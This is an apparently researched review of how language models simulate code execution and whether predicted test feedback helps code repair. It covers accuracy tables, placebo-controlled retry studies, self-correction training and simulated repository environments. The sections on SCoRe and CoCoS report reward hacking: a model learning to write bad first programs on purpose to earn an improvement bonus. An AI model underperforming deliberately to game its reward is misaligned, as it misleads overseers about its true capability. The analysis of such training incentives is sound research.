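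The researchers tested four models, three of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of seven settings. For GPT-5.6 Sol, "off" means the lowest reasoning level that the provider offers. The table gives percent accuracy on completed responses.

| Model | Reasoning | Short run, output | Long run, output | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
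| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Reasoning makes the largest difference. Over all four tasks, it raises the score of GPT-5.6 Sol from 25.2% to 74.8%, DeepSeek V4 Pro from 8.6% to 63.8% and Qwen3.8 27B from 6.3% to 39.4%. The comparison is inexact because each provider defines its settings differently. Still, the results suggest that a model needs a chain of reasoning to trace the program, so simulation can't save compute by skipping it.

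Scores on short runs are the most relevant to a repair loop on contest problems. Accuracy on intermediate values would matter more if the loop passed on the simulator's whole explanation, as Maimon and colleagues hope to do. On the same long inputs, GPT-5.6 Sol gets 77.0% of final outputs right but only about 65% of intermediate values. Some of that difference may come from the answer format, since the intermediate tasks require several values at once.

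On the NetworkX routine, GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning solved 6 of 120 tasks, but none of the 60 that require intermediate values. The other six settings solved none of the tasks. One routine cannot represent library code in general, but these results suggest that simulation may be unreliable on software repositories, where programs constantly call such routines.

#### Does length cause the errors?

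In the Python cases, each model gave answers for the same program on a short input and a long one. Of 2,397 pairs of answers, 528 were right only on the short input and 147 were right only on the long input. Accuracy was 15.9 percentage points lower on the long inputs, with a 95% interval from 12.1 to 20.1. Because the programs were identical, the difference must come from the input.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* warns against attributing the whole drop to length. A longer input can also make the program take different branches, produce larger numbers, or require a longer answer. In a regression that controlled for the task and the model, neither the number of steps nor the peak amount of data in memory was clearly linked to errors. A model may also recognize the algorithm or work out a formula instead of tracing the program, and then the number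 of steps hardly matters.

*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) isolated the effect of execution length with a simpler program, which only swaps the values of five variables, between 8 and 128 times. Every step is equally hard and the answer is always the same size. The official CWM model, which wrote out a structured trace, became less accurate as the number of steps grew, and its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. It usually went wrong by miscopying the next line of the program, which made all later values wrong too. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, CWM was still 90% accurate at 128 steps. Length itself can therefore cause errors, at least when the model has to trace every step, and CWM's main difficulty was keeping its place in the program.

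Errors also depend on the type of data. Text made up 46% of the outputs in CRUXEval but 73% of CWM's wrong answers. In short programs that applied five operations in a row, CWM was right every time on numbers, lists and other non-text data, but only 25% of the time on text. Rahmani attributes this to how text is split into tokens. The same letters can form different tokens depending on their neighbors, so CWM can fail to find a short piece of text that is present. This weakness could affect predictions for contest problems such as Backspace, which consist entirely of text operations.

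### What prediction errors do to a repair loop

The accuracy of single predictions gives a rough estimate of how often a repair loop receives misleading feedback. Suppose each prediction is right with probability a, errors are independent, and a problem has m public tests. For a correct program the real output equals the expected output (setting aside problems with several valid answers). Any wrong prediction therefore produces a false alarm, which is a predicted failure for a program that would pass. The program escapes only if all m predictions are right:

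$$P(\text{no false alarm}) = a^m$$

With three tests and the joint CWM model's accuracy on DMC, this is 0.802³, or about 0.52, so nearly half of all correct programs would receive at least one false alarm. The table gives this share for other accuracies and numbers of tests.

| Accuracy per prediction | 1 test | 2 tests | 3 tests | 4 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.802 (CWM, DMC) | 20% | 36% | 48% | 59% |
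| 0.865 (CWM, LCB-IO) | 14% | 25% | 35% | 44% |
| 0.930 (GPT-5.6 Sol, short runs) | 7% | 14% | 20% | 25% |
| 0.770 (GPT-5.6 Sol, long runs) | 23% | 41% | 54% | 65% |

More tests make the feedback worse in this respect, although with real execution they would make it better.

A missed failure, where the loop predicts a pass for a program that would fail, needs a special kind of error. The prediction must be wrong and also happen to equal the expected output. Let h be the probability that a wrong prediction does so. For a program that fails exactly one of its m tests,

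$$P(\text{missed failure}) = (1-a) \cdot h \cdot a^{m-1}$$

When the output is a number, a wrong prediction will rarely match the expected output by chance. For example, if the simulator wrongly predicts `-4` for the largest-number program that starts from 0, and the expected output is `-1`, the prediction still indicates a failure. With h = 0.01, a = 0.802 and three tests, the chance of missing a failure is about 0.1%. For a single yes-or-no answer, h is 1 because there is only one way to be wrong, and the chance rises to about 13%.

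Random errors thus make a predicted failure much less reliable than a predicted pass. In the repair loop of Maimon and colleagues, about two thirds of first programs on DMC pass the public tests. With three tests and h = 0.01, about half of the programs with a predicted failure would pass, but almost no programs without a predicted failure would fail.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in a different task. Its method turns a model's written reasoning into a program, alters the question, and compares the program's answer with the model's own. The model answers only 28.6% of the altered questions correctly, so the two answers often disagree even when the original reasoning was right. They agreed for 54.5% of correct reasoning traces and 16.4% of wrong ones. The method therefore promotes a candidate answer when the two agree but never demotes one because they disagree.

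#### Errors shared by the writer and the simulator

A faulty program is much more likely to go undetected if the simulator misreads it in the same way as the model that wrote it. The simulator then predicts the expected output when the program prints something else, as in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*. If this happens on half of all failing tests, a program that fails one of three tests goes undetected with probability 0.5 × 0.802², or about 32%, compared with 0.1% if errors are purely random.

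Such shared errors cannot cause false alarms, because a correct program prints the intended output. On correct programs, a simulator that predicts output from the code's purpose may do better than one that traces each line, since it has fewer steps to get wrong. Two simulators with the same average accuracy can therefore differ in whether they cause working programs to be broken or let bugs through.

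### Why so few correct programs break

Maimon and colleagues found that the loop turned about 9% of correct first programs on DMC into wrong ones, which is far below the estimated false-alarm rate of 48%.

Part of the gap comes from assuming three tests. The median problem in CodeContests has only one public test, and assuming one test instead of three lowers the estimate to 20%. Errors also cluster by program, so they affect fewer programs than independent errors would. In Spiess and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 was right on 79.6% of new inputs. If its errors were independent, it would get all ten inputs right for about 10% of functions, but it did so for 56%.

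The model's accuracy is probably also higher on correct programs than its 80.2% average. If three quarters of the runs give the expected output and the model predicts 90% of those correctly, it needs only about 51% accuracy on the rest to reach that average. The training makes such a difference more likely, because the reinforcement-learning examples for output prediction contained only correct programs. If so, the low breakage would come with more missed real failures, because the model would be less accurate on incorrect programs.

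A false alarm also doesn't have to lead to a wrong program. The model can overrule it or write another correct program, which is likely on a problem it has just solved. With one test and a 20% false-alarm rate, the observed breakage implies that fewer than half of the false alarms end in a wrong program. False alarms could therefore be fairly frequent even though the breakage rate is low.

With a limit of three programs, the model used 2.38 turns on average, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the final "submit" response counts as a turn. If it doesn't, the model made 1.38 revisions per attempt out of a possible two, so it revised its first program in at least 69% of attempts. Only about a third of first programs fail a public test, so many of these revisions would be unnecessary. If the "submit" response does count, the model made only 0.38 revisions per attempt, which is consistent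 with few false alarms.

Some breakage may be unrelated to the predictions, because the model also has to judge the code when it decides whether to submit or fix it. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked models whether programs met their descriptions, without giving them any test results. GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of correct HumanEval programs when asked only for a yes or no, 58.5% when also asked to explain its answer, and 73.2% when the prompt asked for a corrected program as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 26.2% to 36.0%. Self-RLEF's prompt also combines the verdict with a request for new code, which may help explain why the untrained Qwen3-32B lost so much accuracy in the loop.

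Models can also be biased toward approving incorrect programs. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) tested whether 14 models could tell if programs satisfy properties such as memory safety. The models wrongly approved a program 1,069 times and wrongly reported a violation 148 times. It is therefore hard to infer how a model trained for repair behaves from models without that training. Recording the real output beside each predicted one in the simulated loop would show how many alarms are false and how often the model acts on them.

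## Placebo controls and revision without any test results

Accurate predictions help a repair loop only if the content of the feedback affects the next program. A retry can also succeed because the model gets another chance, or because it is told that the last program was wrong. Researchers separate these effects with controls like the placebo in a drug trial. In blind resampling, the model writes a new program without seeing the failed one. With a placebo prompt, the model sees the failed program but gets either no test result or uninformative text in its place. If real test results do no better than these controls, predicted results are unlikely to do better either.

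### Repair against the same number of fresh programs

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala et al., 2023) compared repair with independent sampling, using the same number of programs for each. The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter Code Llama on HumanEval and 300 APPS problems. After a failure, the model read the real error message, explained the bug and wrote a new version. An attempt counted as successful if any of its programs passed.

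The result depended on how Olausson and colleagues split the programs between first attempts and repairs. On APPS, GPT-4 with ten first programs and one repair of each did 1.05 times as well as with 20 independent programs. With two first programs and ten repairs of each, it did 0.97 times as well as with 22 independent programs. The largest gain for GPT-4 on APPS was 8%, while GPT-3.5 gained only slightly, and only with many first programs. They found it hard to predict when repairs would do better than fresh attempts, because the problems on which repairs succeed are mostly those on which a fresh attempt succeeds too.

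They suspected that poor explanations of the bugs were limiting self-repair, so they tried explanations from a stronger model and from human programmers. With the stronger model's explanations, the weaker model's repairs beat both its own self-repair and independent sampling at every budget. For the human explanations, 16 programmers explained 40 failed GPT-4 programs, with two people for each program. GPT-4's repairs passed 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% with the human ones. On competition problems, the hardest group, the rates were 3.7% and 14.7%.

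Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of 80 GPT-4 explanations to be clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of 80 human ones, even though GPT-4 had real error messages to work from. The content of feedback can therefore matter a great deal, but the helpful content here was a correct diagnosis. Self-RLEF gives the model only predicted outputs, so the model has to diagnose the bug itself.

### Random and withheld feedback in RLEF

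Gehring and colleagues ran a similar control on models they had trained for repair, whereas Olausson and colleagues only prompted theirs. For each problem, they took an incorrect solution to an unrelated problem, ran it on that problem's public tests, and showed the model the results. If none of the unrelated problem's incorrect solutions failed a public test, they used the error from a program that only raises an exception.

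With this random feedback, pass@1 fell for both the 8B and 70B models, and it fell further with more turns. Pass@10 fell only slightly because the models still wrote varied programs.

The control still gave the model some true information. The dialogue ended as soon as a program passed the real public tests, so a further request for code implied that the last program had failed. The drop in pass@1 therefore measures how much the details (the input, expected output and actual output) help a model that already gets a correct verdict.

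Gehring and colleagues also trained an 8B model without feedback. After each program, the prompt only asked for another try, and the model always wrote three programs. It solved 12.2% of the validation problems and 10.9% of the test problems, compared with 17.2% and 16.0% for RLEF. Its test score equals that of the model trained on single responses, so training it to rewrite programs without test results brought no gain on the test problems.

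This experiment changed two things at once, because the dialogue also no longer stopped when a program passed the public tests. A model that solved the problem on its first try had to write two more programs, and only the last one counted. Some of the 5.1-point loss on the test problems may come from the model replacing correct programs with incorrect ones.

A test result thus provides a verdict, which a system can use to stop or to choose a program, and details, which a model can use to fix one. In the coding studies that follow, real tests determine when an attempt has succeeded, whatever the prompt contains. Every arm therefore gets the verdict, and the studies measure the value of the details. Self-RLEF, by contrast, has to predict both the verdict and the details.

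### Anchoring on the failed program

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on the 378 tasks of MBPP+. Each model first wrote one program per task. If the program failed, the model got up to eight retries under one of four prompts. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Prompt for the retries | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
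| No retries | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Blind resampling | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and a notice that it is incorrect | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and real test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with a written diagnosis before the new program | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Real test output seems to gain 12.2 points at 1.5B when compared with no retries, but it scores 6.1 points lower than blind resampling. Showing the failed program with only the notice also scored lower than blind resampling, by 6.1 points at 1.5B (p = 0.006, the probability of so large a difference if the prompts were equally good) and 6.9 points at 3B (p < 0.001). At 7B the differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Adding the real test output to the failed program gained 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points at 1.5B, 3B and 7B, none of them significant. Blind resampling also used the fewest output tokens,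 at 63,000 for the 1.5B model compared with 129,000 for real test output and 345,000 with the diagnosis.

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, in which a model that sees its failed program tends to make small edits to it when it should try another approach. When the model saw the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were almost identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. The written diagnosis weakened this tendency but didn't remove it.

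Verma also tested whether a longer prompt distracts a small model by adding two solved programs from other tasks, and found no significant effect. The penalty also appeared without the compression used to fit the models on a small graphics card, and in two DeepSeek-Coder models, where it was 13.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters and 4.5 points at 6.7 billion.

Across six configurations, the penalty was smaller when the model's first attempts were better, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation is still about 0.92 without one very weak model that stands far from the rest. This makes sense if anchoring is the cause, because a better model's failed program is usually closer to a correct one. The trend also means that the penalties measured here probably overstate what a much stronger model, such as the 32-billion-parameter CWM model in Self-RLEF, would lose.

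### When facts from failed tests help

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on harder tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. It kept the 290 task-model pairs for which none of eight earlier programs had passed the public tests. Each model then made four new attempts per prompt. A task counted as solved if a program passed both the public tests and a hidden set.

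| Prompt for the new attempts | Solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Blind resampling | 26 |
| Request for a corrected, different solution, without any code | 23 |
| Failed program and up to six failed tests | 26 |
| Failed tests only | 15 |
| Failed program and generic advice | 11 |
| Failed program only | 8 |

The placebo is generic advice with the same layout and number of bullet points as the list of failed tests, but no information about the task. The model solved 22 cases with the real list that it did not solve with the placebo, and 7 cases went the other way (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons). It also solved 18 more cases with the real list than when shown the failed program alone, an approach that did much worse than blind resampling.

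Adding the facts about failed tests only made up for the harm of showing the failed program. With both in the prompt, the models solved 26 cases, the same number as with blind resampling. With each of these two prompts, they solved 20 cases that they did not solve with the other, so the prompts may suit different tasks. When shown the failed tests without the program, the models solved fewer cases than with blind resampling, although the difference could be chance. Leaving out the failed program was therefore not enough to make the facts useful.

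İşcan repeated the comparison on 60 further cases, where the placebo beat the real facts by 3 cases to 1. The sample is too small to refute the main result, but it shows that the benefit of the facts is not yet firmly established. Prompts with code were also about three times as long as those without, so part of the harm may come from length.

#### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found that showing a small model its failed program works worse than blind resampling, and neither found that test results gave a significant advantage over blind resampling. Their results differ on whether facts from execution help once the failed program is in the prompt.

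Verma's and İşcan's results differ less than they appear to, because Verma's percentages include tasks that the model solved on its first attempt, where feedback plays no role. Among tasks that failed at first, real test output recovered about 10 more of 152 (6.6%) than the notice did at 3B, which is close to İşcan's gain of 18 out of 290 (6.2%). At 1.5B, however, Verma found no gain on 164 failed tasks, and at 7B the gain was about 3 out of 110.

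The choice of tasks probably explains part of the remaining difference. Verma kept every task on which one program had failed, and blind resampling then solved about 42% of them with a 1.5B model. İşcan kept tasks on which eight programs had failed, and blind resampling solved 9%. Information about the bug can help more when further tries rarely succeed. On MBPP+, İşcan's 1.5B Qwen model solved 6 of 47 such tasks when given the program and facts, but only 1 when given the program alone. Verma tested the same model on the same benchmark and found no difference.

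The studies also differed in which failed program they showed. Verma used the previous attempt, while İşcan used the program that had passed the most public tests so far, which is a better starting point for a small fix. Scoring cannot explain why Verma found less benefit from feedback, because Verma's feedback came from the same tests that decided success, which should have increased the measured benefit.

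In 109 of İşcan's cases, the best earlier program had passed at least a third of the public tests. Giving the model that program and its failed tests solved 10 more of these cases than blind resampling did, but İşcan noticed this pattern only after seeing the results. In later experiments on such cases, neither the model's own nearly correct code nor an execution trace did better than a content-free placebo. Feedback may be most likely to help when a program is nearly correct, but experiments with these small models haven't reliably shown an advantage.

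### The same controls on tool calls and robots

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured anchoring directly from a model's probabilities. It compared how likely a model was to write a failed action before the failure and after the failure was recorded in the prompt. The main setting is a simulated office in which a model calls tools, for example to look up a contact. In all six models tested, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, recording the failure made the model more likely to repeat the call. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

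To find the cause, Gumaan added a neutral version of the record, which acknowledges the call without saying whether it worked. With a for the failed action and C for the context before it, the total change is

$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid C_{\text{failed}})}{\pi(a \mid C)} = \log\frac{\pi(a \mid C_{\text{neutral}})}{\pi(a \mid C)} + \log\frac{\pi(a \mid C_{\text{failed}})}{\pi(a \mid C_{\text{neutral}})}$$

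The first term on the right is the effect of having the call in the prompt, and the second is the effect of the error message. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the terms were 9.9 and 4.0. Across all models, the first term accounted for 83% of the increase. The models were therefore mostly copying text from the prompt.

Gumaan found the same with faulty MBPP programs and real Python error messages in tests on three models. The error message made the failed program slightly less likely, but copying had a far larger effect. The faulty programs were correct solutions with one deliberate mistake, so the experiment doesn't show how models treat their own errors.

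Telling the model not to repeat the failed call did not help. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the failure made exact repeats more common, because a model that always picks the most probable token gives the same answer to the same prompt. Blind resampling therefore works only if the model samples with some randomness, as in Verma's retries. Fewer repeats do not necessarily mean more solved tasks. With İşcan's prompt, which included failed tests but no code, the model had nothing to copy, yet it solved fewer cases than with blind resampling.

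In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) found that feedback helped a lot and that the benefit came from the general advice it contained. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote programs that made a simulated robot arm lift and stack cubes. After a failure, the simulator reset the scene, a fixed rule classified the error, and the next prompt included matching advice, such as to grasp the object before lifting it. The model then wrote a new program without seeing the old one. The table gives the share of 252 initial failures that the model recovered from within five retries.

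| Retry condition | Recovered |
|---|---|
| Blind resampling | 68.3% |
| Advice matched to the failure | 85.3% |
| Advice from other failures on the same task, usually of a different type | 86.1% |
| One fixed piece of advice per task | 86.1% |
| Failed program shown, with matched advice and a request to edit it | 21.4% |

Matched advice beat blind resampling by 17.1 points (95% interval 9.9 to 24.2). Advice from other failures worked just as well, so the benefit seems to come from reminders about the task that would have been useful from the start. Without that second comparison, one would conclude that the model had learned from its error. When Aphale and Singh used the prompt with fixed advice on the first attempt in 700 new scenes, initial success rose from 19.3% to 36.9%, though the wording of the request also changed.

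The low score for editing is consistent with anchoring, but that condition also changed the instruction, so it isn't clear how much of the loss comes from seeing the old program. On a different task, fitting a nut, the standard advice to grasp an object at its center was wrong, and recovery was 82.5% with the advice compared with 97.5% with blind resampling. Misleading feedback can therefore be worse than none, which is also a risk when a simulator predicts the wrong output.

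None of these placebo studies trained a model to use feedback, and nearly all their models had at most 7 billion parameters. RLEF's random-feedback test is closer to Self-RLEF because its models had been trained to repair code. After this training, they made larger changes instead of repeating their last program, and these changes succeeded more often when the feedback was relevant. Training can apparently overcome much of the anchoring that makes test results useless to an untrained model.

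### Training a model to revise without test results

A model can also learn to check and revise its program without any test results, real or predicted. When real tests select the final program, each extra program raises the chance of success. Without them, a fresh second program is on average no better than the first, so blind resampling is a baseline with no expected gain. If revision improves average accuracy, the model must be finding its own mistakes.

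Prompting alone rarely achieves this with small models. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to revise its MBPP programs. Simply asking for a revision raised accuracy from 43.8% to 44.6%. When the model criticized each program before revising it, accuracy fell to 38.2%, because the revisions fixed 2.8% of programs and broke 8.4%.

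#### SCoRe

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) presents SCoRe, a method in which the model attempts each problem twice. After the first attempt, whether or not it is correct, the model receives a prompt stating that there might be an error and asking for a corrected solution. During training, correct answers are rewarded using a checker, but the checker's result is never included in the model's input.

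With ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts, the model tends to learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it. The reward still rises because the first answer improves, but the model doesn't learn to correct anything. SCoRe's first stage is meant to prevent this. It rewards only the second attempt and uses a strong KL penalty to keep the first close to the original model's, so the model can raise its reward only by making the second attempt better than the first.

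The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which reimplements SCoRe as a baseline, gives 1 for each correct answer and a bonus of 10 times the second reward minus the first. In total, a wrong answer followed by a correct one earns 11, two correct answers earn 2, two wrong ones earn 0, and a correct answer followed by a wrong one earns -9. The large bonus discourages repeating the first answer and penalizes replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. But it also creates an incentive to fail on purpose the first time, which Cho and colleagues describe as a form of reward hacking.

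#### CoCoS

Cho and colleagues found that SCoRe's first stage did not work for Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose reward fell to zero. They trace this to the model's habit of copying its first program. When the second program was wrong, it was almost identical to the first in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. A penalty that keeps the first program from changing then keeps the second from changing too. The reward did not collapse when they fine-tuned the model beforehand to write a different second program. The copying that hurts small models at inference can therefore also stop them from learning to revise.

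Their own method, CoCoS, drops the special penalty on the first attempt. With r₁ and r₂ as the shares of tests that the two programs pass, the reward is

$$R = (r_2 - r_1) + \gamma r_1$$

With γ at 0, the reward depended only on improvement, and the model learned to write bad first programs. The two attempts became nearly identical when γ was 1, because only the second program affected the reward. Cho and colleagues chose 0.5, which makes the reward r₂ − 0.5r₁. For a given second program, a better first program still lowers this reward, but first attempts improved in training, presumably because a good first program makes a good second one more likely.

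On MBPP, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with CoCoS had an accuracy of 45.0% on its first attempt and 54.2% on its second. The second attempt fixed 11.0% of programs and broke 1.8%. A model trained with reinforcement learning on only its second attempt went from 46.4% to 48.6%. On HumanEval, which was not in the training data, CoCoS gained about 3 points.

Some of these repairs require little understanding of how the code runs. In one published example, the first program uses the wrong function name, so the tests cannot call it, and the second program changes only the name. In another, the first program calls a Python function in a way the language no longer supports. A model can find such mistakes by rereading the code, and simulating the run would add little.

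#### ReflexiCoder

*ReflexiCoder* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-8B to write a program, a reflection on possible bugs and a revised program in a single response. Real tests score every version during training, but the model does not receive the results. The reward depends on whether the final program passes and whether each revision passes more tests than the version before it. It also favors few revisions, and a response in the wrong format earns no reward.

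On LiveCodeBench, training raised accuracy from 37.8% to 52.2% when the model wrote only one program. With a prompt that asks for reflection, the trained model scored 54.1%. Across all seven benchmark scores, reflection added 0.2 to 1.9 points to the trained model's single-attempt score, so most of the benefit came from writing better first programs. Because the single-attempt and reflection scores come from different prompts, they don't show how often a revision fixed or broke the program before it.

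The model almost always reflected exactly once, whether or not the program needed it. The reflection prompt also shortened the model's reasoning, and on HumanEval the model used about a third fewer tokens than without reflection. The small gain therefore required no extra compute, whereas Self-RLEF's loop has to simulate every public test for each new program.

### Controls that Self-RLEF still lacks

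On CodeContests, Self-RLEF's loop with simulated feedback improved on the score of its own first programs by 5.4 points. This gain is larger than ReflexiCoder's from reflection and smaller than CoCoS's on MBPP, but the models and problems differ too much for a direct comparison. Nobody has trained SCoRe, CoCoS or ReflexiCoder from the same CWM model and compared it with Self-RLEF on the same problems. That comparison would show whether predicting outputs is better than learning to reread a program.

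Selecting among ten independent programs (best@10) is the closest Maimon and colleagues have come to testing blind resampling. It scored higher than the self-repair loop, though not at equal compute. This fits the placebo studies, in which fresh programs often did as well as repairs when there was a reliable way to choose the best one. A simulator may therefore be more useful for judging programs than for giving details to a repair model.

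They have not run the loop without the simulated test reports, using a prompt that shows only the problem and the current program and asks the model to submit the program or fix it. They also have not tried a prompt that states only whether each test is predicted to pass. Comparing these two with the full loop would show how much each of three things helps: looking at the program again, seeing predicted verdicts, and seeing predicted outputs.

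Feedback from an unrelated problem would be a less clean control here than in RLEF. Self-RLEF has no real tests to end the dialogue, so an irrelevant report of failure could lead the model to rewrite a correct program. A lower score would then reflect both the loss of useful information and the harm from false reports of failure.

Without a control that omits the reports, we can't tell whether the predictions contribute more or less than the 5.4 points. They contribute less if the trained model could find many of its bugs by rereading, and more if rereading alone would break more programs than it fixed, as self-criticism did for the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B.

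## Simulated environments for whole software repositories

Whole software repositories take far more work to set up than contest programs, so simulation could save more there.

The usual benchmark for work on repositories is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues (mostly bug reports) from 12 Python projects on GitHub. An agent, a language model that issues commands in a loop, receives the issue and the project's files. It searches and edits the files, runs scripts and tests, and submits a patch, the set of lines it has changed. The patch must pass the tests that failed because of the bug without breaking the tests that passed before. In a set of similar tasks that Sun and colleagues collected for training, the reference patch changes about 19 lines on average, and about 44 tests are used to check whether a patch is correct.

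Few candidate tasks turn out to be usable when researchers run them. *SWE-Next* (2026) executed 102,582 candidates and kept 2,308, about 2%. Some of the others may have run without problems but been rejected for another reason, such as having no test that fails before the fix and passes after it.

Agents can now do part of the setup work. *DockSmith* (2026) trains a 30-billion-parameter model to build environments in Docker containers. In *EnvAgent* (2026), a group of agents writes the build instructions for a project and repairs them when the build fails. On a benchmark of 54 repositories and research projects, the group built 43.5 working environments on average, compared with 23.5 for the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. Setting up real execution is therefore becoming easier, although about a fifth of these projects still had no working environment.

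### Real files and predicted runs

SWE-World, a system by Sun and colleagues, uses language models to simulate only the resource-intensive part of the environment, which is running the project's code. The agent reads and edits real files in a simple sandbox, since these actions don't require any of the project's libraries.

| Agent's action | Source of the response |
|---|---|
| List, search or open files | Real file system |
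| Edit a file | Real file system |
| Run a script or some tests | Transition model |
| Submit the patch | Reward model, which predicts the final test report |

File operations take little compute, and actually running them also prevents a serious error. A language model that simulates a folder can invent files, and the agent would then plan its fix around code that doesn't exist. In SWE-World, the agent always sees the project's actual code, including its own edits.

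The transition model reads the command, the code that the command would run, the agent's changes so far and a description of the issue. It predicts the printed text, any error messages and the exit code (0 if the command succeeded). In one published example, the agent wrote a script to reproduce a bug in Django, a web framework. The predicted output matched the real output almost line by line, including the failed check at the end. Sun and colleagues don't report how often the predictions are right, and they measure the model's quality only by its effect on the agent's success.

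Sun and colleagues trained both models on records of real runs. Two strong agents, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, worked on tasks from three public datasets in real containers, with up to 100 turns per task. For every command that ran code, the researchers saved the context and the output. They kept failed attempts, since a wrong patch still produces genuine output, but discarded runs in which the container was broken. For the transition model, they fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 32 and 72 billion parameters on the resulting 26,000 examples.

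They also wanted the simulators to reason before predicting. A larger reasoning model was given each context and its real output, and wrote a chain of reasoning that led to that output as if it did not know the result. Another model removed examples whose reasoning was invalid or gave the output away. Unlike the prose traces of Maimon and colleagues, these explanations don't follow a recorded execution, so their intermediate steps may not match what the program did. The benefit was small for the transition model. With the 32B version as simulator, the agent solved 55.2% of tasks without the reasoning and 56.0% with it, a difference of four tasks.

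### The cost to a working agent

To measure the simulation gap, Sun and colleagues kept the same agent, MiniMax-M2.1, and changed only the source of the command output. They judged every final patch with real tests. They also tried two general models as simulators, with a prompt but no special training.

| Source of command output | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Real containers | 68.4% |
| Trained transition model, 72B | 60.2% |
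| GLM-4.7, prompted | 59.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, prompted | 56.2% |
| Trained transition model, 32B | 55.2% |

The agent lost 8.2 points with the 72B simulator and 13.2 with the 32B one, or 41 and 66 of the 500 tasks. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of such a difference is about 2 points, so both losses are too large to be due to chance. Training helped a relatively small model match much larger ones, but the 72B simulator's lead over the prompted GLM-4.7 is only four tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

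The two trained simulators differ in reasoning as well as size. The 72B version uses reasoning before it predicts, while the 32B score in the table matches that of the 32B version without reasoning. When both use reasoning, the larger model's lead shrinks from 5.0 to 4.2 points.

The experiment lacks a condition in which the agent can read and edit files but not run anything, so we know how much performance drops when the simulator replaces real execution, but not how much the simulator improves on having no execution at all. A strong agent may fix many bugs just by reading the code. If it solved 58% of tasks this way, the 72B simulator would recover only about a fifth of the benefit of real execution. If it solved 40%, the simulator would recover about 70%. The contest experiments did have a baseline without feedback, the single-turn model.

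### Why training data suffers less

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues used the simulator only to produce training data. The same expert agents generated two sets of 5,700 trajectories (records of an agent's thoughts, commands and the responses to them), one with real containers and one with SWE-World. A model fine-tuned on the simulated set solved 52.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.4% for a model fine-tuned on the real set.

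The difference is four tasks in 500, which is no evidence that simulated data are better. With a standard error of about 2.2 points, the true difference could range from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 5.2. The result rules out a loss as large as the working agent's, but not a loss of two or three points. Adding 3,600 real trajectories to the simulated set raised the score to 53.8%, but that model was also trained on more data.

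It is unclear whether the fine-tuned models read real or simulated output while they worked on the benchmark. Sun and colleagues scored the final patches with real tests, but in the main results they list the sandbox and language models as the environment for their own models. If the output was simulated, the model trained on simulated trajectories had an advantage because it had already seen that kind of feedback in training.

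Even so, there are good reasons to expect a smaller loss in training data. For a working agent, a false report can cost the task. When a false report misleads the agent during data collection, the attempt usually fails and the filter discards it, since the training set keeps only trajectories with a successful verdict. The cost is then an additional attempt. If the simulator lowers the agent's success rate from 68.4% to 55.2%, collecting the same number of successes takes about 24% more attempts. (In SWE-World the verdict is also a prediction, so some wrong patches probably stay in the data.)

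The fine-tuning also trains the model to imitate the agent's thoughts and commands, not the simulated responses. A wrong output in a successful trajectory is only context, and the agent's reaction to it may still be sensible. Much of what the model learns is how to work, such as finding the relevant file, reproducing the bug, making a small change and testing it. The expert can demonstrate this with plausible output, even if the output isn't correct.

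*From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) goes further by first building a very large set of trajectories without any execution, then adding a small set with real execution feedback. The tasks come from a pool of more than 180,000 in over 3,500 repositories, and only some of them have working containers. If models can learn most of the useful behavior without execution, a simulator for training data has to improve on this less resource-intensive method as well as on real execution.

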